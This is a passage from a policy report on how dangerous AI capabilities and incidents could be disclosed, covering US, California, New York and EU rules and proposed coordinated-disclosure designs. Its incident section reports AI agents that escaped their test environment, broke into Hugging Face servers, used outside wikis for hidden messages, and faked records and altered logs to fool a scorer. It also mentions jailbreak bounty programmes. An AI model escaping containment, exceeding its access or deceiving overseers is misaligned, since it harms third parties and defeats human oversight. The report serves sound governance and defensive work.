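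The playbook depends on working relationships, which have suffered. Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that the Trump administration had ended an important mechanism for collaboration and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. The playbook could still work for a developer that discovers hackers using its model. The university team could send its result to the same people at CISA, but they are not biologists, and the playbook gives them no instructions for handling a finding outside cybersecurity.

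### California's SB 53

California has had its own reporting law, SB 53, since January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for both developers and the public to report "critical safety incidents". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds:

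- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

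The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Help does not count if it consists of information already publicly available in a similar form. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

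A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the office or the state's attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law doesn't require them to.

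The university team would struggle to complete the form, which asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident in the statute's definition require someone to have been harmed, and the fourth requires a deceptive model. The definition therefore excludes most capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone, although the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the law as letting people report "potential" incidents.

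The legislature seems to have wanted more than this. It wrote in the bill's opening findings that incident reports will help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But under the definition the legislature adopted, the government would usually learn of such a capability only after someone had used it.

SB 53's other provisions help the team more. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them, although they do not have to answer. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds when a model crosses one. If the team's evidence suggests that a model has done so, a company that ignored it could be violating its own framework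 and therefore state law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that had confirmed the team's result would risk breaking the law if it announced that the model was harmless.

Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information from the incident reports every year, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it safer for companies to be candid.

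### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature that brought it much closer to California's law. The main difference in reporting is that large developers will have 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Their reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

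From January, a large developer may have to report a serious incident to two state offices on different timetables. Neither law requires the developer to send the same report to a federal agency, where most of the government's technical expertise is. A shorter deadline also does little to get a finding like the university team's reported, because the deadline applies only once there is an incident.

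### If the finder works for the developer

Suppose an employee who tests the model for biological risks gets the same result, and her managers tell her to drop it. If she works in California, she is in a better position than the university team, because SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but she doesn't need to show that the company broke the law. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

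The statute protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer in the sales department, who came across a dangerous result would not clearly qualify. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, and people in the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate the problem, but not reports to journalists. "A federal authority" should include CAISI as well as the FBI, but the statute can't make a federal agency investigate.

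New York's general whistleblower law protects more people. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

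Federal law has no equivalent for AI companies, although Congress is considering one. The existing statutes protect particular kinds of disclosure:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A dangerous model counts only if the company has misled investors about it.
- A 2016 trade secrets law gives immunity to someone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Having a dangerous model may violate no law at all.
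- Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code covers employees of most federal contractors and grant recipients. It extends to evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the recipients it protects include members of Congress, inspectors general and law enforcement agencies.

The last of these could apply to the university team if a federal grant paid for the study. It would stop the university from punishing the researchers for going to the FBI, but not the AI company from closing their accounts or suing them.

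### Bug bounties, terms of use and safe harbour

The developer is the only organisation that can change the model's safeguards, so the team would probably contact it first. Several developers pay for reports. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single "universal" jailbreak that got past its safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions. That year Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past its filters on questions about biological and chemical weapons.

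Those programmes reward ways around safeguards, whereas the team's volunteers may have used only ordinary questions that the safeguards never blocked. That failure is arguably worse than a jailbreak, but it doesn't fit a jailbreak contest. OpenAI also vetted applicants and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who signs one before testing may be unable to warn a DNA supplier, or another developer whose model has the same weakness.

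Developers' terms of use are a further difficulty. They commonly forbid people to seek help with weapons or to bypass safeguards, and a careful study of biological risk can look much like misuse. The company can end the study by suspending the researchers' accounts, and in principle it can sue them. Some developers make exceptions for approved researchers, but then the company decides who may examine its product.

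Safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research, would reduce this risk. But according to HSToday's *CISA Publishes Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the advice from CISA and its partner agencies covers reports about software, networks and hardware. A company can therefore follow all of it without protecting someone who tests what a model knows about pathogens. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies to also promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who follow agreed rules. This second promise matters at least as much to an outside team, because companies close accounts far more readily than they file lawsuits.

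The government offers researchers little protection of its own. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime statute for good-faith security research. The policy covers only work on security flaws and does not bind companies. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research on generative AI. It reasoned that researchers' main obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms, which the exemption would not have changed.

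### The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws

Longpre and a larger group of security, legal and AI researchers made a broader, three-part proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). People who find flaws would use a standard report form and follow shared rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many types of flaw, with legal safe harbour. New infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone the flaw affects, including other developers.

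The form would record which version of the system the finder tested, what happened, which policy the behaviour appears to violate and how to reproduce it. This would make a report easier for a developer to interpret than an email from a stranger. The proposal also calls for distributing reports, because developers use similar methods and training data, and their models often share flaws as a result. If the university team told only one company, that company's competitors might keep selling models with the same flaw.

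The evidence for the proposal is a review of existing practice and a comparison with software security, where similar arrangements took decades to develop. This makes a good case that AI lags behind software security, but it doesn't show how much faster developers would fix problems if they adopted the form, because nobody had tried it at scale.

The proposal would still work fairly well for the invented case. Developers' policies forbid using their models to make biological weapons, so a model that gives beginners real help with making one fails by its developer's standards. The proposal would work less well for hacking skills, which may not violate any policy.

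### If the developer makes the finding

Finally, the developer may discover the capability itself. Before release, it could ask CAISI to check the result under their testing agreement. It could not use the executive order's framework, which is for cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule would have required the developer to answer questions about such tests, but it never took effect.

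SB 53 imposes two duties that come close to a capability report. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, though it may leave out details to protect public safety or national security. This duty does not require it to tell officials anything before the public can use the model. The second duty applies earlier and requires a large developer to confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries could give the office an early warning, but they could also arrive three months late, and the office has no stated duty to alert anyone.

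If the developer discovers the danger after release, neither duty clearly applies until it releases another model or the danger affects its internal use. Until then, the developer could fix the problem without reporting it.

It could also tell its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum is most interested in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is one of the few existing channels that explicitly accept reports of a capability even when there is no flaw or incident to report.

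But sharing is voluntary, and a company may hesitate to tell its rivals what its next model can do. Outside researchers can't use the channel directly. The university team would have to persuade a member company to share the finding, and couldn't check whether the company had done so.

### Which findings have a route?

The table covers routes open in early December 2026, plus New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. "None" means no route is designed for that type of finding, though anyone can still write to an agency or a company.

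| Finding | Route for an outsider | Route for the developer | Deadline | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | The software's maker, VINCE-NT or Gold Eagle | The same | None | Nothing by law, but CISA may disclose the flaw after 45 days if the maker does not cooperate |
| Way around a model's safeguards | The developer's bug bounty, if it has one | Frontier Model Forum, for members | None | Nothing |
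| Incident that meets California's definition | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office from January 1, 2027, if its law also applies | Developers only: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, in California; 72 hours in New York | California must review developers' reports and may review the public's |
| Dangerous cyber capability | None | Before release, the classified federal framework; Frontier Model Forum, for members | None | Nothing that the public documents specify |
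| Dangerous biological or chemical capability | None | CAISI, by agreement; Frontier Model Forum, for members; California's risk summaries | At release, and about every three months for internal use (California) | Nothing beyond keeping the internal-use summaries secure |
| Model evades control but nobody is hurt | None, unless it deceived its developer in the way California defines | The same | 15 days if it meets California's definition | California must review a developer's report that meets the definition |
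| Employer ignores a danger | Not applicable | For covered employees: managers, California's attorney general or a federal authority | None | The employer may not retaliate; no authority has to investigate |

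## What did the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 show about disclosure?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got around their restrictions and reached other organisations' systems. In the most serious incident, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone, and outsiders were the first to make most of the incidents public. A disclosure channel could have warned some of the affected organisations sooner, but it could not have made OpenAI notice the problem or investigate it fully.

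In the table, "not public" means that the main public accounts give no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When those affected knew | When the US government knew | When the public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | By July 16, through their own monitoring; OpenAI admitted its role to them on July 20 | FBI: from Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew (press reports). Administration: from OpenAI, before the July 21 announcement (one unnamed source) | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI, which named itself as the source |
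| Customer's environment on Modal | From July 9 | By July 28 | Not public | Not public | July 28, from Modal |
| German website | From May, for about two months | Disputed: perhaps June, perhaps August | June, when a moderator began deleting pages | Not public | September 4, from researchers and Reuters |
| Other websites | Mostly May to July | Not public | Mostly not public | Not public | September 9, from researchers and the press |
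| US government websites | June 17 for the Education Department; other dates mostly not public | By September 25 | Education Department: September 25, from researchers. Others: not public | The government was the affected party | September 25, from OpenAI and researchers |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest account of the break-in is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that should have kept them away from the open internet. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

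- **May 26:** Agents in training reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed at around the same time.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and shut it down. Testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
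- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced an intrusion but did not say who was behind it.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the agents' improvised message board, which another team had seen in use in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

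On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the affected software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI's staff knew how to report a software flaw and did so within a day. The incident was also evidence that the models could take over a server inside a leading AI company, but there was no comparable routine for reporting that.

Hugging Face had meanwhile gone to the FBI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it identified its own agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the bureau. Their letter relies on press reports. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) traces the same sequence to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

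### Modal's customer and other services

The agents launched part of the attack from a testing environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face mentioned the environment in a technical write-up on July 27 without naming Modal. The next day Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. He said the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

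OpenAI updated its original statement the same day to say the incident involved four accounts at four services. Its August report describes one of the services only as "Organization 1". The agents stored material from the attack in a user's account there, and OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to the service. The report's section on these third parties does not say when OpenAI told them.

### The German website

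Starting in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, trading advice on how to cheat at their tasks and hide what they were doing. These agents were not part of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who call themselves the Nightingale Collective found the messages in late August. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

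Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the company knew much sooner. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI. The researchers infer that staff found the agents and shut them down. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that, by the researchers' account, this had happened by June. If so, OpenAI knew its agents were posting on an outside website before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the evidence is circumstantial.

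Four people also told Reuters that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It also said that the wiki activity did not belong in that report because it was unrelated to Hugging Face. On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In its statement, the company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, but did not say when it had learned of the episode.

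On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had found similar messages elsewhere. One counted 18 further sites and another 23, but Reuters could not verify every claim. The sites included a high school chemistry wiki and link shorteners at two universities. Reuters described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI gave no count of its own, but said its review had found nothing as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

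Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not been in touch. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

### US government websites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said the agents had seen only public information and that it had found no sign of a compromise (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The disclosure was partly prompted by Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, which said it had found new details of the agents' activity on government sites and brought them to the company.

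Transluce also announced that day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the attempt to June 17, when agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests, apparently while looking up school statistics. Transluce told the department 100 days later, on September 25. The department said it had found no evidence of any impact.

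Cable and colleagues list further activity on sites of the White House, the Defense, Justice and Commerce departments, and agencies in five states. They found no case of agents reaching non-public information. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings. An earlier report, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), described agents taking public crime figures from an FBI site.

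### What Congress asked

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a letter to OpenAI on August 10 and received a reply on August 31. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter on September 2. Two of the questions he listed as unanswered concern disclosure:

- How many times in the past year had a model in internal use gone outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events had OpenAI disclosed to anyone?
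- Had OpenAI shared information about the Hugging Face incident with law enforcement or any government agency? "Your response names none," he wrote.

Casar set a deadline of September 15. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published a later answer. OpenAI's other statements cover only part of what he asked. In September it wrote that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported, but it did not say which agencies it had told about Hugging Face, or when. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour and included six reports on cases from the previous six months, which are examples rather than a full count.

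On September 9, Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might be using other sites and why it had not disclosed this. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, started his own inquiry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

### The briefing before the July announcement

OpenAI may have had a better answer to Casar's second question than it gave. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* cites one unnamed person who said the company briefed the Trump administration before its July 21 announcement. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, so officials probably learned of its role about a day before the public did. A briefing that soon would have been well within California's 15-day deadline.

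Informal contact can therefore be quick, at least for a company with OpenAI's connections. A week later Sam Altman was in Washington and expected to meet officials at the White House, Treasury and Commerce. But the public doesn't know who received the July briefing, what OpenAI told them or whether anyone had to act on it. State attorneys general were still working from news reports on August 3. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI briefed US officials about the German website before Reuters wrote about it. The person who hosts a hobbyist wiki in Austria also doesn't have OpenAI's access to the White House.

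### Did any law require a report?

Nolan found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The federal testing framework was voluntary, and New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect. The remaining law to consider is California's SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents don't fall under its categories that require injury or catastrophic harm.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the law's remaining category, a model that deceives its developer. The non-profit METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. The test was meant to measure hacking, so OpenAI could not easily say it had set out to provoke deception. However, the reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms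 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). To count, the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. It is also uncertain whether the internal model meets the law's computing threshold, because OpenAI describes it only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. He is probably right about the websites, but the Hugging Face case is arguable. If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had to file a report with the state, but such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

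Investigators have since turned to subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI one in August. California's opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can obtain information a company hasn't disclosed, but only if investigators already know to ask for it.

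The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst ones. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German website but would not say when, so outsiders cannot check whether the report was on time.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU duty applies only to models on the market, and the internal research model was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, and it had been on general sale since July 9, two days before. OpenAI could still argue that the version under test, without its usual safeguards, was not the product it sold.

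### Which failures could a channel have fixed?

A reporting channel would have helped most with notifying the people affected. Several groups of researchers searched for the agents' traces separately, got different counts, and had to find site owners themselves. A coordinator could have combined their lists and contacted the owners, including federal agencies.

An early report might also have connected the two companies sooner. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, but the companies didn't compare their findings until July 20. If OpenAI had reported the July 5 server takeover, a coordinator who also had Hugging Face's report could have matched the two within days of the attack. OpenAI's report might also have prompted someone to question the decision to resume testing on July 7, though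 a coordinator with no power to stop a test could only have raised concerns.

Reuters' sources say some staff wanted a wider investigation and met resistance. If they are right, a coordinator would also have given those staff an alternative to taking their evidence to a journalist, though they would have needed protection from retaliation.

OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in, so it could not have reported it before then. According to Casar, about 700 agents took part in the attack and none alerted a human. Better monitoring would have caught them sooner. Better communication inside the company might have too, since one team's observation in May did not reach the people who needed it in July.

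A reporting channel also cannot make a company investigate. OpenAI set the terms of the METR and Redwood review. Forlini says the review covered July 7 to 13, while Casar says June 26 to July 13. Either way, the review left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers had only a few days at the company's offices. A coordinator that relied on voluntary reports would have received only what OpenAI had chosen to look for. To learn more, the coordinator would have needed the power to demand the logs.

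## How would a dedicated channel for dangerous capabilities work?

A dedicated channel would give everyone who discovers a dangerous capability one office to report to. That office, the coordinator, would check each report, judge how urgent it is and privately warn the people best placed to respond. The United States has no such office, but researchers have published a detailed design for one, and comparable systems have operated in cybersecurity and aviation for decades.

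Joe O'Brien and his co-authors set out the fullest design in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, published in June 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profits and revised the design in response to the experts' criticism, but nobody has tried it out.

### What counts as a dual-use capability?

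"Dual-use capability" is O'Brien's term for a dangerous capability. It reflects the fact that some of these abilities also help defenders. His team took the definition from Executive Order 14110, Biden's order of 2023: high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
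- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or concealment

Many of the experts thought this definition too vague, and O'Brien's team agreed. A company that can't tell what counts as a "serious risk" might report everything to avoid a penalty, which would overwhelm the coordinator. Or it might report very little because it fears the law would not protect a report outside the definition. The team wanted NIST to work out clearer thresholds with industry. It also wanted the definition to include skill at manipulating people and the ability to operate and spread without human help.

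The team suggested that the channel also accept reports about a model's tendencies, if those tendencies were worrying enough. OpenAI's agents showed why this matters. People were alarmed that the agents could break into a server, but also that they hid their actions.

### From a report to a response

Only developers would have to report, and only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In a shorter version of the design written for Congress, Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted officials to be able to change that threshold. Officials might lower it if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, or raise it if models of that size turned out to be fairly safe. Anyone else who found a dangerous capability could report it voluntarily through an online form. Whistleblowers would have their own route to officials who understood AI.

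A developer's report would identify the model, list every dangerous-capability test and its result, describe current and planned safeguards, and state how much computing power was used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because the coordinator doesn't need these details to judge a danger and they are what a spy would most want to steal. O'Brien's team also wanted penalties for developers that failed to report or reported inaccurately.

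The team proposed ranking the reports by adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws. It sorts flaws by the response they need, from "Track" for the least urgent to "Act" for the most, based on questions such as whether attackers could automate their use and how badly the public would suffer. This is more useful than a score out of ten, which doesn't specify a response. But two analysts could both call a danger "high" when one means 10 expected deaths and the other means 1,000, so the scale would need rough numbers. Reports from known testers could carry an electronic signature that moved them to the front of the queue.

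Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them from five to ten companies. That is nearly as much as CAISI's basic budget of $10 million. They adapted the figure from CISA's spending on software flaws, so it is only a rough guide.

The coordinator would send serious reports to a working group for the danger in question. O'Brien's team tentatively proposed six groups.

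| Danger | Proposed lead | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Homeland Security | Energy, State, Defense and Commerce |
| Biological weapons | Health and Human Services | Homeland Security, State and Defense |
| Cyberattacks | CISA | Energy and Treasury |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | Homeland Security, State and Commerce |
| Deception and manipulation | CISA | FBI, Federal Trade Commission and Federal Election Commission |
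| Models acting on their own | The coordinator's own staff | Treasury |

A report would go to all members of a group at once, so the coordinator would not have to decide each time which agencies to tell. If hundreds of people might die, the president and the National Security Council would take over.

A group's options depend on the danger. Officials could test similar models to see how far the capability had spread, or ask DNA suppliers to improve their screening. The developer could restrict access, delay a release or protect the weights better. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model. If the capability was finding software flaws, defenders could use the model to find and repair them.

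These measures take time, so the design works only if hostile people either don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. If the danger is that a model will escape control, the developer must also be able to contain it.

The design is weakest on when to tell the public. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes public, but O'Brien's team did not set a publication date or a test for when secrecy should end.

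### What has changed since 2024?

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS as the coordinator partly because it already received test results under Biden's order. Trump rescinded the order, so BIS no longer has that advantage. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither BIS nor CAISI now has a mandate to collect compulsory reports of AI incidents, and proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

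In 2024 there was also no federal clearinghouse to build on. Gold Eagle now has some of the infrastructure a dangerous-capabilities channel would need, but it lacks the necessary biologists.

The danger has grown faster than the original plan assumed. Kraprayoon and colleagues saw no immediate concern that the models of 2024 could meaningfully help attackers, and they proposed a small office that would work like a fire alarm and could expand later. Claude Mythos Preview appeared less than two years after that proposal.

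Defenders may also have less time than in O'Brien's example of a cyber capability, where a hostile country needs a year to build a comparable model and American defenders fix the worst weaknesses by then. CAISI measured a gap of only four months for the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, so a coordinator that took two months to assess a report could use up half of it.

Mehta adapts the O'Brien design to models that companies use internally. Developers often run their most capable models internally first, and most existing rules apply only when a product is released. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was mostly the work of an internal research model. Mehta's version would also take reports of stolen models and of early signs that a model was escaping control. The working groups would be independent of the companies, and a company's staff could not help judge that company's reports. Each group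 would agree in advance on emergency steps, such as cutting a model off from the network.

### Lessons from cybersecurity and aviation

Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. CERT/CC tells people who report a flaw to expect a response within three days. Worldwide, the number of flaws reported each year rose from 6,487 in 2015 to 48,176 in 2025, according to *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, from Estonia's cybersecurity agency, RIA. Those figures measure the growth in disclosure, but not how many attacks it prevented or how much of the work CERT/CC did. CERT/CC already handles some problems with AI models. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* includes a January 2025 notice about a way to bypass ChatGPT-4o's security. Because a capability in one company's model may well exist in another's, an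 AI coordinator could copy CERT/CC's practice of warning several makers at once, often including some whose products turn out to be safe.

A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to create information-sharing centres, where competitors warn one another about attacks. The financial industry's centre opened the following year and now has members in more than 70 countries. Companies evidently find it worth joining, but its membership doesn't show how many attacks its warnings have stopped. The most useful feature for AI is a shared set of rules for handling sensitive warnings. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, for example, senders mark each message with a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. O'Brien's team considered such a centre for AI but preferred a government office, because capability reports affect national security and need strong protection. The team also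 worried that a centre covering every kind of AI risk would get too many reports to spot the urgent ones quickly.

Aviation has the best evidence that people will report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to pay for one and asked NASA to run it, because pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. By its fiftieth anniversary it had received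 more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The reports also helped shape the 1981 rule limiting distractions for pilots during critical parts of a flight.

Much of the trust in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) comes from how it treats reports and the people who send them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff remove anything that identifies the sender and eventually destroy the original. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or people with a violation in the previous five years. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends the warning to the FAA, an airport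 or whoever else can act on it.

The separation between receiving reports and punishing people would carry over well to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws the same lesson from aviation, warning that companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them if companies, regulators and investigators are not independent of one another. A compulsory system can also protect the people who use it. European aviation law requires reports but removes names and protects the people who report from punishment, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes.

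Anonymity would be much harder to copy. Thousands of American pilots fly the same types of aircraft, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of a new model's abilities could easily reveal which company built it. NASA also doesn't verify the reports it receives, partly because others can investigate its warnings. An AI coordinator might have only one report of a capability and would need to check it before warning the industry.

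### What a channel's designers would have to decide

#### What triggers a report

Test results would be a more relevant trigger than computing power, but developers have been reluctant to commit to particular scores. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that xAI was the only developer whose safety framework named the tests it would use, and even xAI had not settled which scores would require a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks to a framework in which the company said only that it would "aim to share" information about serious dangers with governments.

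A sensible rule might use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and test results to decide what they must report immediately. Regular reports would still be useful. Several of O'Brien's experts warned that many small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any one of them triggering an alert.

#### Confidentiality

O'Brien's team wanted to keep trade secrets in reports exempt from public-records requests. It also wanted the coordinator to collect as little sensitive information as possible.

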